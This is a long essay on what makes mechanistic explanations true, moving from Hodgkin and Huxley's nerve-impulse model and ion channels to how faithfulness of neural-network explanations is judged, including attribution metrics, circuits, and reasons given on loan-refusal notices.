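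However, neither a nor b stands for a nerve or a muscle. The same equation also describes two people coordinating their limbs, although they don't share a nervous system. Kaplan and Craver therefore consider the model an accurate description of a widespread pattern that still needs explaining. Defenders of such models reply that this one unifies very different systems and correctly predicts how long the fingers take to settle after a disturbance. Both are real achievements, but they would not help a neurologist who wants to know which injuries would stop the switch.

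Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, applies the same standard to models of the computations that brains perform. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that a model can meet this standard without including every detail of the mechanism. The standard only separates models with some information about the inside of a system from those with none.

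### Three demands in one word

Someone who wants a mechanistic explanation to be true may be asking for any of three things:

- **Existence:** the parts in the explanation are real.
- **Correctness:** the explanation describes those parts and their activities correctly.
- **Completeness:** it leaves out nothing relevant.

An explanation of the ideal gas law that treats molecules as points meets the first demand, that the parts exist, because gases do consist of molecules. It fails the second, that the parts are described correctly, because molecules aren't points. A sketch of the heart may meet both demands and fail the third. An explanation that relies on parts that don't exist fails both of the first two, since it can't describe those parts correctly.

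Craver (2006) leaves some room for error by requiring a description to be "true (or true enough)", but he adds that the model must also correctly characterize the details of the target's own mechanism. This second requirement is needed because a description can be true of the wrong thing, as everything in the blueprint of the two sticks is true of the sticks.

We can judge whether a mechanistic explanation is true without settling what an explanation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished an "ontic" conception, on which explanations are things or structures in the world, from an "epistemic" one, on which they are representations of the world. On the ontic conception, a beating heart itself explains why blood circulates, and a heart can't be true or false. But anyone who writes the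 explanation down produces a description, which can be true or false. Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel note in *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence* that mechanists of both kinds have required accurate descriptions.

### An equation for the nerve impulse

The best-known test case is the nerve impulse, or action potential. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. During an impulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back again, all within about a thousandth of a second. In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current through the membrane, based on experiments with a giant nerve fibre of the squid:

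I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the currents of potassium ions, sodium ions, and all other ions together (the "leak"). The potassium, sodium and leak currents would stop at the voltages V_K, V_Na and V_l, respectively. Each G is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily the ions can cross the membrane when their path is fully open. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. At a given moment, n⁴ is the fraction of the potassium conductance in use, and m³h is the fraction of the sodium conductance in use.

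Hodgkin and Huxley successfully used the equation to derive, among other things, the shape and threshold of the impulse and the short period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite. They calculated that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and in the real fibre it travelled at 21.2.

They chose the powers to fit the measurements. If an experimenter suddenly raises the voltage and holds it there, the potassium conductance hardly changes at first and then climbs steeply. When the voltage goes back down, the conductance starts to fall at once. A variable that approaches its new value at a steadily decreasing rate has no slow start, but its fourth power does. The table shows this for an n that rises from 0 towards 1, with time in units of n's time constant.

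| Time | n | n⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

When n falls back from 1 to 0, n⁴ falls immediately, and four times as fast in proportion.

Hodgkin and Huxley remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better than the fourth, but that the improvement was not worth the extra complication. The choice matters little, because with a 10% shorter time constant, n⁵ stays within 2.5 percentage points of n⁴ throughout the rise. For sodium, they could have used one variable but found it easier to fit the curves with two.

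### Why Hodgkin and Huxley did not call it an explanation

The powers suggest a mechanism in which a path for potassium opens only when four particles in the membrane have all moved into position. If each particle is in position independently with probability n, the probability that all four are is n⁴. Similarly, m³h is the probability that three particles have moved to open a path for sodium and a fourth is not blocking it.

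Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind, but they wrote that the success of their equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They thought quite different equations could have described the data equally well. Hodgkin later recalled that they had first considered a carrier that would take ions across the membrane, but dropped the idea because it could not account for some of their results. They then realized that they could learn only very generally what sort of system was at work from electrical measurements alone.

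Craver agrees with their judgement. He compares n, m and h to the circles in Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which correspond to nothing real. He also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that tables of numbers could have replaced the formulas for the conductances.

Marcel Weber disagrees and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is explanatory because it identifies causal relations behind the nerve impulse. Craver answers that an equation by itself, like the pendulum formula, doesn't show which variable is the cause. This is true, but Hodgkin and Huxley also had experiments in which they set the voltage themselves and observed how the currents responded.

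Siegel and Craver offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They distinguish "etiological" explanations, which cite the causes of an event, from "constitutive" ones, which describe the parts whose activity makes up the phenomenon. If Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops, the ideal gas law can help explain why it popped, but not why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that they do. Similarly, the 1952 equation can help explain why the potassium conductance rose at a particular moment, since the voltage had changed, but not why the membrane responds to voltage in this way. So Weber seems right about the first question and Craver about the second. Craver also allows that the equation, together with what physiologists already knew about ions and membranes, gave a partial explanation of the impulse.

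### What researchers found in the membrane

In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through pores in proteins, that sodium and potassium have different pores, and that the pores have gates. Many colleagues thought this premature. According to Hille, at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that it implied nothing about mechanism.

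Craver uses the later history to show how scientists can tell real parts from invented ones. He gives several criteria, which he does not regard as a complete list:

- The part has a stable set of properties. Biochemists determined the composition of the channel proteins and described how they respond to voltage and to various chemicals.
- Researchers can detect it by independent methods. They have purified channels, recorded the current through single ones, altered them by mutation and studied them with X-rays.
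- Researchers can use it to change other things. By acting on sodium channels, for example, they can change the voltage across the membrane.
- It exists in the conditions that the explanation is about, and not only in contrived laboratory conditions.
- It matters to the phenomenon. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, prevents the impulse, while the cell's DNA makes no difference to the impulse's shape.

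A judge can now go through the model part by part.

| Part of the model | Support in 1952 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium and potassium carry separate currents | good | confirmed |
| The sodium conductance rises quickly and then shuts off, while the potassium conductance rises more slowly | good | confirmed |
| Four particles open each path for potassium (n⁴) | none | the channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor |
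| Three particles open each path for sodium, and one closes it (m³h) | none | the channel has four voltage sensors and a separate gate that can block the pore |
| The opening and closing of a sodium path are independent | none | the gate closes more readily once the channel has opened |

The neuroscientist Bruce Bean, whom Colombo and colleagues quote, wrote in 2007 that the account in the first two rows had been "confirmed beyond doubt". The evidence for the other rows is mixed. The sensors are parts of the channel protein, not separate particles that move around in the membrane. The number four for potassium is right, but Craver calls such matches fortuitous, which seems fair because Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power partly for convenience.

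If an explanation must refer to things that exist, the ions, the membrane and the currents meet that requirement, but the particles do not if taken literally. The description of the currents is correct to a good approximation. In 1952, most of the explanation for why the voltage rises and falls was known, but there was no account of how the membrane changes its conductance or why the changes happen when they do.

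When a sodium channel opens, a very small amount of charge moves within the membrane. This "gating charge" appears to play no part in the cell's signalling, but Craver argues that any model of the actual mechanism has to account for it. Side effects like this are useful for judging models, because two models that predict the same impulse may predict different side effects.

### Whether "actual" means true or well confirmed

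Colombo and colleagues think that a how-actually model is the one the available evidence supports best, provided that the support is strong enough. It does not have to be true. They build on an argument by Daniel Weiskopf. Scientists say that a how-possibly model may turn out to be a how-actually model. This would make little sense if the difference were one of truth, because testing a model changes the evidence for it, not whether it is true. Colombo and colleagues add that Craver himself calls the particle model "how-possibly" because Hodgkin and Huxley had no evidence for it over its rivals. Povich, who otherwise defends a view close to Craver's, also treats the distinction as one of evidence.

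This seems right as an account of how people use the labels. In 1952, no one had enough evidence to call the fourfold structure of the potassium channel actual, although it was. But that doesn't make truth irrelevant, because evidence is always evidence that something is the case. People may accept a model when it is the best confirmed, and accepting it means accepting that it is true.

Colombo and colleagues go further and develop an antirealist version of mechanistic explanation. On their account, scientists define parts and activities as they build a model, and accept the model if it is useful and fits well with the evidence and with what they already accept. They do not have to believe they have discovered a mechanism's parts. Colombo and colleagues give two reasons for this caution. Scientists have often replaced well-confirmed theories with ones nobody had thought of before, and mathematical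 results show that a more coherent set of beliefs is not in general more likely to be true.

Craver's example of a nerve impulse that works by means of Swiss cheese looks like a problem for antirealism, because such a model might predict the right voltages. Colombo and colleagues answer that an antirealist would also reject the model, because it would not fit with what biologists accept about cells. A stronger objection is that researchers block channels, mutate them and record from them one at a time, rather than just defining them. Colombo and colleagues reply that experimenters rely on theory to know that their instruments work, and judge an intervention partly by how well its results fit with everything else they accept.

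Both replies have some force, but they apply more to particular experiments than to the evidence as a whole. X-ray studies, mutations and electrical recordings depend on largely different theories, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all pointed to the same protein and it didn't exist. The antirealist account also faces Hempel's worry that new evidence alone could turn a good explanation into a bad one. It seems more natural to conclude that the earlier explanation was always wrong, but people had good reasons to accept it at the time.

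Still, Colombo and colleagues are right that even the best-supported model may contain parts that nobody should believe in yet. A judge can allow for this by giving a separate verdict on each part, as in the table above, and stating the evidence for it.

### Whether more detail is always better

Critics have often read the mechanists as claiming that every added detail improves an explanation. On that view, adding the position of every atom would improve an explanation of the nerve impulse, which is hard to believe.

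Craver denies holding this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Siegel and Craver also reject it, and refer to a reply in which Craver and Kaplan argue that only relevant details count. In *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, Miłkowski (2016) defends Craver and Kaplan's position for computer models of whole brain regions, and argues that details that make no causal difference do not belong in an explanation.

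Which details are relevant depends on the question. The number of sensors is essential to explaining why the potassium conductance starts to rise so slowly. After half a time constant, the conductance has reached only 2% of its final value with four sensors, whereas it would have reached 39% with one. An explanation of why the cell's voltage comes back down after the impulse can leave out the number of sensors and say only that potassium ions flow out. In Craver's view, people choose the question, but whether a detail is relevant to it is an objective fact.

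A harder problem comes from Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. She describes models of a nerve cell that are accurate and still do not explain why it releases chemical signals when it receives them:

- One cites a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the arrival of a signal but has no effect on what follows.
- Another divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
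- A third follows every atom.

The model with the vibration is the easiest to reject. If it presents the vibration as a cause, it is wrong, and experimenters could show this by preventing the vibration. Otherwise, it contains a true correlation but no explanation.

The four chunks are a harder case because they exist and do affect one another. Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no adequate rule for excluding such parts. One could reply that the model is a very poor sketch rather than a false explanation. It correctly implies that cutting the cell in half would stop the signal, but it can't be used to predict the effect of tetrodotoxin. Ranking models by how many such questions they can be used to answer puts this one well below the textbook account, but it doesn't settle where to draw the boundaries between parts.

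The same measure does not rule out the model with every atom, because that model would answer the most questions if anyone could use it. To reject it, mechanists have to say that most of its details are irrelevant to why the cell releases its signals. But the atoms make up the channels, and changing enough of them would change the result. Siegel and Craver acknowledge that philosophers still need a theory of when a part is relevant to the behaviour of a whole, and of how to find the appropriate level. Until they have one, whether an explanation is complete will remain partly a matter of judgement.

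### Loosening the link between model and mechanism

Several philosophers accept that explanations should be about mechanisms but consider the mapping rule too strict. Povich holds instead that a model explains a phenomenon if it provides approximately correct information about whatever the phenomenon depends on. He points out that one can give such information without describing any part of the mechanism, for example by saying what the mechanism is not like. When Hodgkin and Huxley ruled out their carrier, they learned something about how ions cross the membrane, although they had not yet identified any of the parts involved.

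This is a sensible correction, but it makes the standard very easy to meet. "The nerve impulse does not involve Swiss cheese" is also correct information about the mechanism. Povich can reply that explanations differ in power, and that a better one lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. Anyone who applies his rule should therefore report how much a model explains, because knowing only that it explains something is of little use.

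Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, keep the mapping requirement but revise it so that more abstract models can meet it. They focus on artificial neural networks that scientists use to model the visual system, whose units don't correspond one to one to nerve cells. Others think that some models explain without such a mapping. Lauren Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues this for a mathematical model of nerve cells, and Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, presents work in computational neuroscience that is hard to reconcile with the requirement. Ross uses the idea of a "minimal model", which explains why very different systems behave alike by showing that their differences don't matter. Povich replies that such a model still explains by way of the features that the systems share. If he is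 right, we can still ask whether it is true that the systems have those features.

In *One mechanism, many models*, Hochstein (2015) proposes that an explanation can be spread over several models, each of which contributes something different. He thinks that neither of two common assumptions about models fits what neuroscientists do. One is that a model must depict its target as a mechanism, with interacting parts. The other is that it only has to represent something that is in fact a mechanism.

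The nerve impulse fits this description well. The 1952 equation gives the timing of the currents, a circuit diagram shows how they combine, and models of the channel protein show how the gates open. A picture of the protein would be a poor way to find the voltage. However, the models do not entirely agree, because the equation treats the opening and closing of a sodium path as independent, while later findings about the channel indicate that they are not. Judging the models therefore requires knowing which claims each one is meant to support. Assuming independence does little harm when the equation is used to describe the currents, but it would be a mistake in the protein models, which are used to explain the gates.

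### Which demands survive

Of the three demands, existence is the most defensible. If people explain a phenomenon by what certain parts do, those parts must exist. Hodgkin and Huxley's caution about their particles shows that scientists respect this demand even when a fictional part would give them excellent predictions. The demand applies only to parts the explanation relies on, so a modeller who uses n⁴ purely to fit a curve does not have to claim that four of any part exist.

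A mechanistic explanation can be correct without being exact, as Craver's "true enough" allows. The membrane currents and the assumption that a sodium path opens and closes independently need to be only as accurate as the question requires. But this tolerance does not extend to the choice of mechanism, so an explanation that gives the right voltages to four decimal places is still wrong if the cell works in some other way.

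A mechanistic explanation needs only enough detail to answer the question being asked, and few if any mechanists now demand completeness in general. The test is whether adding the missing detail would change the answer. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model is complete enough to explain why the voltage across a neuron's membrane rises and falls, but not what opens the gates that let ions through.

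## Choosing what an explanation of a neural network must be faithful to

A mechanistic explanation of a nerve cell has to describe real parts and what they actually do. Real parts are easy to find in a neural network, because researchers can look up every weight and activation. Deciding which facts about the network an explanation has to match is harder. Two careful people can test the same explanation and disagree about whether it is faithful, because one checks whether the network needs certain words to produce its output and the other checks whether those words alone are enough.

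### What each kind of explanation claims

Suppose a network reads film reviews and outputs the probability that a review is favourable. It gives "Superb, not boring" a probability of 0.9. One kind of explanation assigns each word a number for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers call these numbers attributions and often display them as a heat map. Another kind, called a rationale, only picks out the words that mattered.

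Neither kind shows how the network uses the words. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a photograph of a dog for which the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". A single weight for each feature also can't show how the effect of one feature depends on another. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives an example from Tim Miller in which someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings changes nothing, since it may have lost one. With two wings it may be a fly, and it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings.

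Other explanations describe the inside of the network. A circuit, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it, is the smallest part of the network's wiring responsible for a task. In a well-known example, a network should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers found parts that detect the repeated name, parts that suppress it, and parts that move the other name to the output. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the general procedure as taking the network apart, finding out what each part does, and putting the parts back together.

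An explanation can also give just the algorithm, such as "find the name that occurs twice and output the other one". It is correct if the network follows these steps, whichever parts carry them out. A rival algorithm, "output the name that did not come last", gives the same answer for every sentence of this form, so we can't tell from the outputs for these sentences which algorithm the network uses.

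People often explain a network with a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that reproduces most of the network's outputs. Chatbots can also explain their own reasoning in words.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the network arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two. For example, a program trained on explanations that people wrote will produce explanations that sound sensible, but nothing in this training makes them match what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing reason that the network did not use. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst kind,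 since the judge will believe it.

An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the network more when the highlighting looks sensible, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the output.

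A faithful explanation may also look bad. If a network rates "not bad at all" as unfavourable because of the word "bad", an explanation that cites "bad" is faithful, but people who expect good reasons might reject it. The opposite mistake, accepting an explanation because it sounds good, is also common. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found chatbots' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

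Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not rate how faithful an explanation is, because anyone who could tell how the network worked would not need the explanation. This is a good reason not to ask people whether an explanation looks right. But people can still use the explanation to predict what the network will do when someone changes the input, and then check the prediction.

Faithful explanations can also be useless to readers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method in which one network describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. The two networks could in principle learn a code that allows perfect reconstruction but that people can't understand.

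### From a yes-or-no test to degrees

When Jacovi and Goldberg wrote, researchers mostly treated faithfulness as all or nothing, and refuted one method after another by finding a counterexample. The tests relied on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg listed without necessarily endorsing them:

1. Two networks give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way.
2. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
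3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

The two algorithms for choosing "Mary" show how the first can fail, at least over a limited set of inputs. The third fails for "Superb, not boring", where the effect of "not" depends on "boring".

Jacovi and Goldberg called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers would probably never find. They argued that an explanation only approximates the network's reasoning and therefore loses information, so it must differ from that reasoning for some inputs. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some groups of inputs but not others.

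The argument applies to explanations that are supposed to reproduce everything the network does, but not to those that only leave things out. "The network ignores punctuation" leaves out almost everything about the network and could still be true for every input. Degrees of faithfulness are still useful, because most explanations of networks claim much more than this.

Later researchers took up the proposal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful if they predict the effects of a given set of interventions to within a given tolerance, and if developers trained the network to handle inputs altered in this way. The second condition matters because deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem,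 because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks or networks.

### Whether an explanation of a network can simply be true

A record of every step in a network's arithmetic is a completely true explanation of its output, and it is always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a proof that the network gives this output for this input. For the small digit-reading network in the University of Oxford's slides, the record for one picture contains 12,960 multiplications. Someone could check them all and still not know why the network took the picture for a 7 rather than a 1, or what it would do with a slightly different picture. Similarly, a record of every collision in a container of gas would not explain why the gas behaves as it does.

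The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that shorter explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original system perfectly, she argues, people could use it in place of the system. An explanation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it at all.

Rudin is more concerned that a stand-in can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. US courts use a commercial system called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The formula could then predict the scores fairly well without showing how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin would call such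 formulas "summaries of predictions".

The first objection is weaker than it sounds. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare stand-ins to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which engineers can trust because they know where it is inaccurate. Suppose a stand-in disagrees with the original in 100 of 1,000 cases, and 90 of these are among the 200 people under 25. It then matches the original for only 55% of people under 25 but about 99% of everyone else, so users who know this can rely on it for people aged 25 or over. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers seldom test where their stand-ins are accurate.

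Knowing where the outputs agree does not answer the second objection. A rule that uses race might match COMPAS's scores for nearly everyone over 25 and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. That error matters a great deal to a defendant who wants to know whether the system used race, and much less to someone who only wants to predict its scores.

For important decisions, Rudin would rather use systems that people can understand directly. A set of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Such rules seem the better choice where they exist, but nobody has found a similarly simple set that can do what a chatbot does. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a system is understandable by design needs testing like any other. Researchers had made this claim about attention, the weights that some networks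 use to combine information from different words, and later studies cast doubt on it.

### Matching the steps inside

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define what it takes for an explanation's steps to match the network's own. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* over a set of inputs to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i,

where xᵢ stands for the network's activations at that layer and sᵢ for the activations that the explanation implies.

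Suppose that a network takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs (a + b)². One explanation might be that it adds the numbers and squares the sum. For 3 and 4, this gives 7 and then 49. But if the network computes a², 2ab and b² and then adds them, its intermediate values are 9, 24 and 16. The explanation then fails because its steps differ from the network's, even though the outputs match for every pair of numbers.

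An explanation that consists of the network's own activations passes this test perfectly, so the test can't be the only standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be short and to help people understand how the network handles new inputs. How precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone who has to guarantee that a network is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly.

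They believe that each network has a single ideal explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned, which researchers should try to uncover. They adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, arguing that it would be a miracle if a network made so many accurate predictions about new cases without having learned some of the real structure of its subject. Similarly, they argue, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of intervening on them, it would be a miracle if it were far from the ideal one.

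This is a good reason to think there is something to find, but it doesn't show that only one ideal explanation exists, because two different descriptions might predict the same activations equally well.

### The search for one true decomposition

Researchers face this problem whenever they divide a network into parts. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, each ideally standing for one thing. But the list depends on the settings. With a longer list, a feature for dogs might split into one for poodles and one for terriers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that such features don't determine a unique mechanism.

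Some researchers treat this as a flaw in the method and look for a better one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for example, presents a way to divide the network's weights instead of its activations, which makes fewer assumptions about the form of the computation.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one correct list of features. They find it in a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, who write of "the true, disentangled features", and in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which refers to carving networks "at their joints". Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and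 they expect different decompositions to suit different purposes.

Each side is partly right, as a small example shows. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1, and the next layer uses only their sum. One can describe the units separately, as 3 and 1, or by their sum and difference, as 4 and 2. Both descriptions are true and contain the same information. The second is more useful because it shows that changing only the difference has no effect on the next layer. This supports the test that Williams and colleagues propose. But the second description passes that test because the next layer uses only the sum, which is a fact about the network that doesn't depend on what the researchers want to know.

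We can accept several decompositions of a network, but not explanations that contradict each other. "This feature responds to dogs" and "these two respond to poodles and terriers" can both be true. But *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two published explanations of the same network that had both seemed valid, although their mechanisms are inconsistent. At least one must be partly wrong, whatever its purpose.

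Researchers should also avoid claiming more than their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes descriptions of what is really in a network from descriptions that merely work for some purpose. Researchers could tell from the activations of BERT, a language network, whether a word was a noun or a verb. But when they removed this information, BERT's predictions of words hardly got worse, so the network seemed to make little use of it. The test that Williams and colleagues propose would also reveal this, because removing the information is an intervention.

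### Three measures that disagree

Attributions and rationales raise a different problem, because researchers test them with several formulas that can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) starts with three of these formulas. Here s(x) is the score that the network gives its own answer on input x, which in the film example is the probability that the review is favourable.

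Two of the formulas apply to a set R of selected words:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, which means that the selected words support the answer by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means that the answer depends on those words.

Suppose that the network gives these scores:

| Words in the input | Score |
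|---|---|
| superb, not, boring | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| not, boring | 0.9 |
| not | 0.6 |
| superb, boring | 0.5 |

One explanation selects "superb" and another selects "not".

| Selected word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| not | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

"Superb" ranks higher on sufficiency and "not" ranks higher on comprehensiveness, and neither result is a mistake. "Superb" alone is enough for a high score, but it isn't necessary because "not boring" is also praise. "Not" is less convincing alone, but removing it makes "boring" count against the film.

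The third formula, infidelity, applies to attributions. It compares the change in the score that the attributions predict with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the input, drawn from a set that the researcher chooses. If I removes some words, φ·I is the sum of their attributions. Lower infidelity is better. Suppose that "superb, not boring" scores 0.8, and that removing "superb", "not" or "boring" alone lowers the score by 0, 0.4 or 0.1 respectively. If the researcher removes only one word at a time, the attributions (0, 0.4, 0.1) have an infidelity of zero. But they also predict that removing "not boring" will lower the score by 0.5, when in fact the score doesn't change. Including this removal with the same weight as the others raises the infidelity to 0.5²/4, or about 0.06.

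In this example, adding "boring" to "superb" lowers the score, but the measures can disagree even when adding a feature never lowers it. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a four-feature input that has a score of 20. Of their three explanations, the first has a perfect infidelity of 0, the second has the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 15 and 14).

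### The choices behind a measure

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published measures differ only in three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the network's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. The table shows five of the eight.

| Measure | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | altered inputs | the score changes as predicted | average |
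| Faithfulness correlation | sets of features replaced by a baseline | the score falls more where the attributions are larger | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected words removed | the score falls | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | the highest-ranked features altered, a few and then more | the score falls | average |
| Sufficiency | only selected words kept | the score stays high | one comparison |

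Each choice can change the result. Doubling the attributions in the film example to (0, 0.8, 0.2) leaves the correlation perfect if the researcher removes one word at a time, but raises the infidelity from 0 to 0.057. The doubling is a fault if people use the attributions to predict scores, but harmless if they only want to know which words matter most.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures all treat an explanation as faithful if its claim about the network's behavior is correct. The measures give different results because the explanation doesn't make clear what that claim is. Selecting "not" could mean that the word is necessary for the network's output or that it is sufficient. People who use an explanation should therefore ask which claim it makes, rather than look for the one correct measure.

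This is convincing for attributions and rationales. But the framework covers only measures that compare the network's scores for different inputs, so they would be expected to share a standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a different standard by requiring the inner steps to match, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that people could disagree at this level too. Anyone judging an explanation that describes a circuit or algorithm has to decide first whether the steps matter.

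### The reasons on a loan-refusal notice

In the United States, the law requires a lender who refuses a loan to tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the law, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The law's purposes include discouraging discrimination and helping applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time.

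Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for systems that predict the risk of default. The procedure starts with an approved applicant's profile and changes the factors, one at a time, to those of the refused applicant. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the change in the score that each factor causes. The notice then lists the factors with the largest averages.

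The result depends on which approved profile the applicant is compared with. Suppose a refused applicant has a credit history of four years and uses 60% of the available credit. The applicant falls short on both measures against somebody with a history of fifteen years who uses 20%, but only on the use of credit against somebody who barely passed with four years and 35%. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the passing mark, because the notice should explain why the applicant did not qualify. One method in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, although the example given for it uses a much stronger one.

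The right approach is less clear when factors work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high use of credit together raise the score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5, each independently. Whichever of the first two factors changes second gets the full 4, and each comes second in half of the orders, so each averages 2. A notice that gives two reasons will therefore list late payments and recent applications.

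Yet correcting the use of credit alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the applicant is 3.5 above the limit and the recorded use of credit is a mistake, fixing that entry would be enough to get the loan. But the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is an incomplete solution. If a penalty of 4 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged. This ranking would therefore give both factors zero, although together they add 4 to the score. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open. If the notice is mainly meant to help applicants find errors, it seems better to start with single changes and check separately for pairs like these. If it is meant to explain the whole difference in the score, the case for the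 bank's averages is stronger.

### What to fix before measuring

As with the weights in a similarity score, a judge should settle the following before seeing any results:

- **The output and the inputs.** An explanation may concern one refused loan or every application, and a method that works for film reviews may fail for legal documents.
- **The claim, in words that could turn out to be false.** "The score falls by at least 0.3 without 'not'" is such a claim. "'Not' is important" is too vague to test.
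- **Whether the inner steps have to match.** They do if the explanation names a circuit or an algorithm, or if somebody wants to know whether a system used race. If people only want to predict the outputs, a stand-in may be enough.
- **The comparisons.** The judge has to decide whether to delete a word or replace it with another, whether to change factors singly or together, and which approved applicant to use as the reference.
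- **The tolerance, and how to combine the errors.** If an explanation predicts 99 of 100 changes perfectly and is off by 0.9 on the last, its average error is only 0.009. That may be good enough for a summary of how the network usually behaves, but not for someone who has to rule out a rare failure.

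## Measuring by intervention how accurate an explanation of a network is

An explanation of a network's inner steps implies something about what would happen if researchers changed one of those steps, and they can test this by making the change. Measures that change only the input can fail to detect errors in the explanation of those steps.

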